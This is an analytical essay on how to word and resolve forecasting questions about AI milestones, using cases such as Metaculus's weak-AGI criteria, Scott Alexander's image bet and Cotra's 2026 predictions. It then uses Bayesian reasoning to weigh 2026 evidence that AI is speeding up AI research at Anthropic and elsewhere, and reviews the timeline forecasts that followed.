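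A system can meet fixed criteria without having the ability they were supposed to indicate, or have the ability and miss the criteria on a technicality. A human judge can allow for both, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market on Manifold, depended on whether "industry experts" agreed that AI had reached that level. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying industry experts are biased. *Long list of AI questions* leaves some questions to the best estimate of a "resolution council". A council can decide questions that can't be settled from public records, such as how much the world will spend on training AI up to 2040, but forecasters need to know who will sit on it.

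### Made, true or still standing

A question writer also has to decide which fact about a claim to ask about. Two cases from earlier sections show how much the answer can depend on that choice.

| Question | Google's 2019 claim of 10,000 years | The October 2025 post about GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will someone make the claim? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the claim true? | No | No |
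| Will it still stand after a year? | Yes, if only a completed simulation counts against it | No |

Questions of the first kind are usually the easiest to settle. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim that year to have developed AGI. Another Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI, resolved no. But even these questions need a rule about who can speak for a company. When OpenAI's president said of AGI "I think we're there", without declaring it on the company's behalf, a question on whether OpenAI would claim AGI that month could have resolved yes or no.

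People usually want to know whether a claim is true, but the evidence may take years to arrive. A question about whether the claim still stands on a given date has a definite answer on that date, but the answer depends partly on how hard people have tried to overturn the claim. On the strictest reading, Google's estimate stood for two years, even though within days IBM had given good reasons to reject it.

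### "Weakly general" AI

The best-known attempt to turn general intelligence into a checklist is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The original text, reprinted in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass the kind of Turing test used to award the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots
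- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret ("the jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall")
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play

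The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees during the game. This rules out four separate programs bundled together.

The SAT criterion could now disqualify a system that is much better at mathematics than nearly anyone who takes the SAT. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is far harder, but a model that has read much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams and so would exceed the criterion's limit. In 2020 that limit was a sensible guard against memorised answers.

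The Atari criterion has a different problem because it converts practice into hours of real-time play, and a language model may stop the game to think. The conversion made sense for the many game-playing programs of the time that learned by playing an enormous number of games at high speed. Notebookcheck describes how a user called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra complete the puzzle game *Portal*. The game froze while Astra was thinking and resumed while it carried out its next moves. The run took about 3,300 tool calls and produced roughly 24 hours of footage, which CozyBlaze cut to two hours. It would have cost just under $600 at OpenAI's usage prices.

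Suppose a model explored all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 5 hours on the game's clock but spent another 150 hours thinking while the game was frozen. The Metaculus text doesn't specify which clock to use, or whether a model has "learned" the game if it read descriptions of the rooms in training. Someone could use either gap to dispute a run that most viewers would regard as a success.

For the question to resolve, someone must demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or its developers must make a "confident credible statement" that it does. If people disagree, the question's author, whom the site lists only as Anthony, votes with two AI experts he chooses. The answer is then the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes much later. For example, if the panel decided in 2028 that GPT-6 Astra had qualified at its launch, the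 answer would be September 2026.

The community's median forecast has changed a lot. The first three figures below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the others come from Metaculus.

| When people forecast | Median date | Time still to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years |
| 2023 | January 2026 | Under 3 years |
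| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 to 13 months |

Between 2023 and June 2026, the median forecast moved more than two years later, although AI improved a great deal. The 2023 forecasters may have been too optimistic about the criteria. Another likely reason is that meeting the criteria requires someone to test a system on all four, and a developer gains little from proving that its newest model can play an old Atari game. The question was still open in the second half of 2026, and the range of forecast dates was wide even though some people think the ability already exists. A quarter of the forecast lay before 23 September 2026 and another quarter after 1 November 2029.

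Making the checklist harder doesn't remove the doubt about what it measures. Metaculus has a second, much more demanding question on general AI. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* saw a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't be one the market's creator is comfortable calling AGI. They had staked very little, so the figure suggests only that some people doubt the criteria.

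### Turing tests that nobody holds

The first criterion refers to a contest that no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* explains that in the final, each of four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes. A program therefore faced 100 minutes of questioning and had to fool half the judges to win silver. The 2019 contest dropped the judges, and no contest has been held since.

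Four judges are too few for a reliable result. If they can only guess, a program fools each with probability 1/2, and its chance of fooling at least two is

1 − 1/16 − 4/16 = 11/16

or 69%. So a perfect imitation of a person would fail nearly a third of the time. A program that fools only 36% of judges, as GPT-4.5 did in five-minute chats without its persona, would win silver about 45% of the time if it kept up that rate. Requiring a system to pass "reliably" helps, but the question doesn't specify how many contests that means.

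Because the text refers to a test "of the type" that would win the prize, the question can still be resolved after the contest has ended. Metaculus' narrower question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, required the contest itself to award the medal, but its range of possible answers started in October 2021, two years after the last contest. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. The question eventually resolved as ambiguous, so none of them received a score.

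Far more people (791) forecast on the Metaculus question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* It closed with a community forecast of 60% and was still unresolved in December 2024.

Manifold's *AGI When?* is about the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality Turing test. Its wording doesn't require an actual contest. One trader asked how anybody could know that existing AI wouldn't pass already, and another replied that no tests seemed to be planned. The 2025 study of GPT-4.5 didn't settle the matter, because the proposed criteria call for interviews of two hours or more. Someone still has to run the test to resolve a question about whether a system could pass it.

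### The image bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would learn to put the parts of a scene together correctly within three years. When the prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the best public model at the time would often put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would take real understanding.

Their terms were more precise than those of most AI bets. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced a picture that was "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

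Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had got three prompts right: a man looking at a cat in a top hat, a child on a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced them all with robots, and he counted one robot as a farmer because it wore a little hat.

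Readers objected, and Edwin Chen's data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Nine approved the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because some thought the object on its rear was a globe rather than a bell. None thought the last robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Even counting the tie as a success, Imagen had only two of the three it needed. Alexander withdrew the claim and added it to his public list of mistakes, according to the wiki page *Edwin Chen*.

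The episode led to another forecasting question, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), which depended on whether Chen was satisfied. The community forecast reached 90%. But when Surge AI tested newer models in January 2024, Chen passed only two prompts, and the question resolved no. Forecasters had to predict both what the models would produce and how strictly Chen would judge details such as bells and lipstick.

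The judges still disagreed. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five. Alexander counted three in the model's pictures from that December, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. By his own count he had won, but he wanted Chen to confirm it and couldn't reach him, so he waited for the date in the contract.

On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five pictures right on the first try, according to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Astral Codex Ten). Gwern agreed, although he had to allow for a yellow tint in one picture to count the ball as red.

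The terms of the bet were easier to meet than the broad claim behind it. If a model draws each picture correctly only 10% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Assuming the prompts are equally hard, its chance of passing at least three of the five is about 77%, so it would probably have won. The lenient terms didn't matter for 4o, which did much better than they required, but the prompts were still fairly simple. When Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven carrying a key, 4o got it wrong.

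In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet on its specifics but denies that AI has mastered compositionality. Both positions are reasonable. The bet also tested Vitor's prediction that these particular failures would persist, which was wrong.

### Ten predictions, scored early

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made ten predictions on her blog about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she listed a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in another post on 13 August, with help from the AI models Fable and Sol (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

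| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2* as well as a top player: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story: close | A film of festival standard: not yet |
| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | A ten-hour game as good as her favourites: not yet |
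| Mathematics | The hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper fit for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |

The last prediction was that AI would not "from scratch, write a paper that could get published" in a leading venue for mathematics or theoretical computer science. After AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, Cotra assumed they had proved her wrong. But when she said so on social media, several people replied that the agents couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she said the prediction had failed "in spirit" but granted that, read literally, it might still hold at the end of the year.

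That one judgment greatly affects her score. Under the Brier rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The penalty for a 20% forecast is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the answer is no and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, sixteen times as much, if it is yes. Cotra could have avoided the problem by asking separately whether AI would find a result worthy of a top journal and whether it would write the paper unaided.

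It is unclear whether an AI has organised a children's birthday party, because nobody has looked hard enough. Fable thought that one probably had, without anyone documenting it, while Sol thought that none probably had, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She also suspected that it might be possible with more elaborate software and a bigger budget than people want to spend on a children's party. In January she had noted that a precise prediction needs a spending limit, and suggested that the default be what a person would charge for the same task.

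Predictions can also change slightly when people restate them. In January the standard for *Slay the Spire 2* was the win rate of "a top player", but by August it was the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier for AI to match. The change didn't affect the result, because the AI agents she found had lost all 21 of their games at a low difficulty setting. It might matter in a closer case.

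### A model question

The Atari criterion and Cotra's game predictions are both attempts to measure whether AI can learn an unfamiliar activity as well as a person. A question on that threshold might be: "Will an AI system learn new video games at least as well as a typical adult player by 31 December 2027?" It would resolve yes if a system equalled or beat the human score in at least two of three games, under these rules:

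| Part | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Three single-player games released after the system's training ended. The score is the number of levels or chapters finished in 20 hours on the game's clock |
| Harness | The system sees the screen and sends ordinary controller inputs. Its software may save notes and reasoning and may freeze the game, but has no internet access and contains nothing written for these games |
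| Competitor | For each game, the median score of 15 paid adults who play video games but have not played this one. Everyone who starts counts, including those who give up |
| Budget | $500 of model use per game at public prices, and one run per game |
| Judge | A majority of three named people with no stake in the result, with two named reserves |
| Waiting period | Six months after the organisers publish full recordings |
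| Later reversal | The answer changes if the judges uphold an objection raised during the six months. After that it is final |

The organisation that asks the question would also have to pay for the test to be run in December 2027 on the three systems that the judges consider strongest. Otherwise the question could end like the one about the Loebner medal. At $25 an hour, the human players would cost 3 × 15 × 20 × $25 = $22,500, and the AI runs would cost at most 3 × 3 × $500 = $4,500. If nobody runs the test, the question should be void instead of resolving no, because no system would have failed the test.

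Using new games prevents a system from relying on walkthroughs in its training data. But the next test will need different games, so scores will not be comparable from year to year. Success would also show only that AI can learn video games, so the question doesn't mention general intelligence.

The harness rule settles the problem raised by the *Portal* run. It allows the game to be frozen because the question tests learning, not reflexes, and it lets the system keep its reasoning because human players remember theirs. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC Prize scores, with and without that help, show how much it matters. However, a yes would be weak evidence of ability at activities that can't be paused, such as driving.

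Counting the people who give up makes the human score represent everyone who tried, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 baseline, which uses only people who completed a level. It also lowers the score that AI has to match. Forecasting when AI will match expert players requires a separate question that compares AI with experts.

The spending limit follows Cotra's suggestion, since $500 pays a person for 20 hours at $25 an hour. A system that needed $5,000 would fail, so the question might resolve no because of high prices rather than a lack of ability. Allowing only one run stops developers from choosing the best of many, but it makes the result depend more on luck. A system with a 40% chance of matching the human score in each game would still pass in two or more of the three games 35% of the time. If three such systems were tested, at least one would probably pass. Using more games would reduce this risk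 but cost more.

The judges would decide only whether the test followed the rules, which leaves less room for arguments like the one over the robot farmer. But they also couldn't fix a bad rule, so if a system found a glitch that let it skip half the levels, they would have to accept the score. Reserve judges are necessary because a judge may become unreachable, as Chen did.

A waiting period gives other people time to find mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported three days after Astra's release that five of the metrics had already changed. A three-month wait would have missed the Caltech reply to Q-CTRL's claim by about two weeks. A six-month wait would have caught four of the seven quantum claims that classical computers have matched. Most of the others took a year or more, and keeping every question open that long would delay the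 scores that forecasters learn from.

Some errors will therefore emerge after the answer is final. If someone showed in 2029 that the system had trained on a leaked copy of one of the games, the answer would still be yes, and forecasters who had correctly doubted the system's ability would keep their bad scores. A second question, on whether the judges still accept the result at the end of 2029, would reward those forecasters without reopening the first.

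## How far to believe a new claim

Even when a forecasting question is carefully worded, a forecaster still has to estimate how likely the claim is to hold up, usually before anyone outside has checked it. One workable method is to start from how often similar claims have held up, adjust for anything unusual about the claimant, and raise the estimate as the claim survives attempts to refute it.

### A starting number

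Classical computers have matched seven of sixteen major quantum claims since 2019, and will probably match some of the other nine later. A forecaster might therefore give the next claim a 40% chance of being sound, meaning that no classical computer of its time could have done the task with any program. This estimate depends a lot on which past claims the forecaster uses for comparison. The larger random circuit sampling experiments have held up much better than the rest, so a new claim of that kind deserves a higher starting probability.

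Most of the claimants in that record had something to sell, so the 40% already allows for ordinary commercial interest. It needs adjusting only if the claimant's position is unusual. Suppose a claim would hurt the claimant's own business, so this claimant is a third as likely as a typical one to announce it if it is false. The odds that the claim is sound then triple from 2:3 to 2:1, which raises the probability from 40% to 67%. Wiersema, for example, helped write D-Wave's original paper and later brought classical methods close to the annealer's accuracy. That result is more convincing from Wiersema than it would be from a competitor.

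The starting probability that a claim is true is slightly higher when its data are public and it is easy to check, because a claimant who publishes everything is inviting refutation. But these conditions mainly affect how quickly a false claim would be overturned.

### What survival adds

Suppose that sound claims are never refuted and that unsound ones fall at a steady rate of r per month. The chance that an unsound claim survives for t months is then e^(−rt), while a sound one always survives. By Bayes' rule, someone who started with belief p should now believe the claim with probability

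p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−rt))

With p = 0.4, r = 0.1 and t = 12, an unsound claim has a 30% chance of lasting a year, so the probability that a claim still standing after a year is sound is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.30), or 0.69. After two years it would be 0.88.

The rate r is the number of serious attempts per month multiplied by the chance that an attempt exposes an unsound claim. One attempt every four months, each with a 40% chance of success, gives r = 0.1. This roughly fits quantum computing, where the seven overturned claims lasted about eleven months on average. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because that average leaves out unsound claims that have not been overturned yet.

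| Who is checking | r | Belief after 12 months, starting from 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several rival groups, with all the data | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| One serious attempt every few months | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| An occasional interested outsider | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0.40 |

Silence is therefore weak evidence for a claim when nobody has tried to overturn it. Forecasters often can't tell whether anyone has, because failed attempts rarely get published. If people are equally likely to be checking at a rate of 0.1 or not checking, belief in the claim is only 0.51 after a quiet year, and further silence can never raise it above 0.57. Finding out who has tried is then more useful than waiting another year.

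Forecasters should also count how long a claim has survived from the date outsiders get what they need to check it. A year-old claim whose data came out last month has survived for one month. Rebuttals need the same scrutiny as claims. A forecaster who treated Algorithmiq's partial laptop simulation as a refutation of Q-CTRL's claim would have lowered their confidence in the claim too much.

### The claim and the trend

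When a claim is overturned, the forecast for when the milestone will be reached may hardly change. Suppose the human baseline on some test is 100, the best AI scores rise by 20 points a year, and a company announces a score of 100 that later turns out to be 92. The expected date then moves back by 8/20 of a year, or about five months. This changes the answer to a forecasting question that closes next month from yes to almost certainly no, but it barely changes the probability for a question that closes in 2030.

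A refuted claim casts doubt on the trend only if the mistake also affects earlier scores, or if the refutation reveals an obstacle that later systems will also face. Neither was true of the withdrawn post about ten Erdős problems.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to 49, and the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. This finding implied a delay and was not grounds to conclude that the scenario would never happen. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the prediction.

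The delay is longer if the competitor is improving as well. If the machine gains m points a year and its competitor gains c, an error of 8 points costs

8 / (m − c) years

With m = 20 and c = 0, this gives the five months in the example. With c = 15, it gives 19 months, and if c is 20 or more, the machine never catches up. In quantum computing, c has often been large, but it is close to zero when the competitor is a person. A false claim that AI has matched people therefore tends to come true after a delay, whereas a false quantum claim may need a much better machine to come true.

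There are exceptions. Amateurs quickly learned to beat KataGo, and people who can use AI improve as their tools do. A claim that AI has sped up a laboratory's research depends on how fast the laboratory would be going now without AI, which nobody can measure because the laboratory no longer works without it.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

One of the most consequential disputes of late 2026 was whether AI had substantially sped up AI research, because a large speed-up could compound as better models build their successors. People on both sides often mix up four quantities: the share of research that AI does, how much faster each researcher works, how much faster the models improve, and how much of that acceleration is due to AI.

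*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records and internal messages and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role in it from 0 (none) to 5 (fully autonomous). None of the work reached 5, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between AI and people.

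Claude is both the rater and the product being rated, and no outsider has repeated the ratings. A steady bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise from under 1%, so the direction of the change is more believable than the level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to bring in outside evaluators.

But even if the 26% were accurate, we couldn't calculate the speed-up from it alone. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If the rest also took half as long, research would be 2.7 times as fast.

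By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The primary source is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

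Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true. If this year's gains take 50% more work than last year's because the easy ideas are gone, and AI does the extra work, AI is a major factor and progress is no faster than before. The company may also have sped up since October. Its faster release schedule isn't much evidence of that, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The measured index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, at least for the period the index covers.

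### The developers who were slower with AI

Sceptics have often cited an early 2025 trial by the nonprofit METR, in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) has since revised its view of what the result means for current tools.

METR let developers choose their own tasks, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. It began a second round in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

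METR doesn't trust these numbers much either. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, seven take 9.6 hours and three take 2, an overall saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble recording their time.

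The 19% result was sound for the particular people and tools studied in early 2025, and it was reasonable evidence against large speed-ups at the time. It is poor evidence about late 2026, and the study did not examine AI research.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current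 acceleration.

Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that evidence, r in the formula is close to zero, so the report won't become more believable just because time passes without anyone overturning it. There was still some check, because METR saw the data and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown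 University, makes the general point that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Anthropic's interests are mixed. Rapid progress may impress investors, but it also brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises that threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

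Exaggeration doesn't explain the August statement, because a company trying to sound impressive would have rounded up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, while agreeing that they posed little catastrophic risk. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. The public data can't settle whether it has, since they give an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

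### Other explanations for the faster trend

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, so theirs may be the same one-off change arriving later. If AI were speeding up research everywhere, progress in the industry's best models should have accelerated a second time, to about four times the original rate, but it hasn't.

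This is the best objection to the 80% figure. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But it claims that AI explains most of the acceleration now, and its reasons for that claim are redacted.

Alternatively, most of the change may have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models alone could support a jump with no change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

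The speed-up caused by AI depends on both the measured acceleration and AI's share of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it 1.72 times as fast.

| Measured acceleration | AI caused 80% | 50% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 (METR, Anthropic's models) | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| 1.63 (dprkay, after a jump) | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| 1.4 (METR, all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.08 |

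Every figure in the table is above 1, but only those in the top left would count as dramatic.

### A cross-check from researchers' output

Estimates of how much faster researchers work provide a rough check. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter equally, so finding improvements k times as fast takes about k² times as much labour. Because growth in computing power supplies part of overall progress, doubling the overall pace requires software improvements to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times today's labour.

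Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which would be enough, but such reports have a poor record. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question had produced an earlier fourfold figure and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. A separate post on METR's own survey that month calls surveys "flawed but useful".

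In July METR tried to infer researchers' output from the amount of code they write. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code of the same quality, a standard economic model gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Under Cotra's assumptions, and ignoring the loss of easy ideas, that much labour would make software improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is lower than METR's later one. It could be too low because it leaves out help with tasks other than coding, or too high if the code is now longer or worse. It fits the middle of the table better than the top left.

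### Putting a number on it

Take the claim that AI has made Anthropic's models improve at least 1.5 times as fast as they otherwise would. Few informed people expected this before November. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Suppose a forecaster initially gave the claim a 20% chance, and thinks a true claim was five times as likely as a false one to lead METR to its conclusion. The odds then rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56%. A month without a rebuttal, at r = 0.1, adds only two percentage points.

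The 20% and the factor of five are judgments, and others will choose different numbers. A probability slightly above 50% still seems about right for Anthropic. AI has very likely sped up Anthropic's progress by some amount. A speed-up by a factor of 1.5 across the whole industry is less likely than not, given Google DeepMind's steady index and METR's lower figure for all developers.

### The forecasts that followed

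The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By August the group had started extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before.

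The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), changed much more. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

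Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the "single biggest source" for the change. They read it as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, and give dates from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
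| Extending how much each gain on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be the result of delayed reasoning training, several of the methods will be wrong for the same reason.

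The first row also assumes that the speed-up of 1.7 is real. In August the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. If METR's report is five times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, a 4% chance rises only to 17%. To go much higher, a forecaster has to conclude that the August model was badly wrong, which it may have been. Lifland and colleagues discuss how it could have failed, but they say they reached no strong conclusions.

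Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 85% if the estimate of 1.7 is right and 25% if it is wrong. A forecaster who gives the estimate a 60% chance of being right should put the overall chance at 61%. Refuting the estimate would lower the forecast from 61% to 25%.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) explains why the dates would not simply return to where they were. If AI didn't cause the faster progress, progress must have become easier for some other reason, and that also brings full automation closer. Davidson updated a lot towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over the research. A twofold speed-up from labour alone counts against the view that a lack of computing power for experiments already prevents acceleration, though the shortage could still begin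 to matter later.

In a debate on 27 November, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The two sides are closer than "2027" and "2040" suggest. Erdil's odds are 1 to 4, while the AI Futures Project's range runs from about 1 to 2 up to 2 to 1. If the events were the same, evidence two to seven times as likely under one view as under the other would close the gap. The project's deadline is a year earlier, so the real difference is somewhat larger. Several possible results would favour one side:

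| Possible result in 2027 | AI Futures Project's dates | Erdil's dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's progress returns to its old rate | Much later | Little change |
| Progress stays at twice the old rate but stops accelerating | Later | Little change |
| Researchers assigned to work without AI get nearly as much done | Much later | Slightly later |
| A second company's data, open to outsiders, show a large speed-up caused by AI | Slightly earlier | Earlier |
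| Progress keeps accelerating while growth in computing power does not | Little change | Much earlier |

Some of this evidence should arrive soon. By dprkay's reading, Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. Over six months, the two rates differ by about 7 points, enough to show up in two or three new models. Compounding is harder to detect. If the pace doubled over the coming year, the index would rise by about 18 points in six months, compared with 14.5 at the current rate. A single unusually good or bad model could hide that difference.
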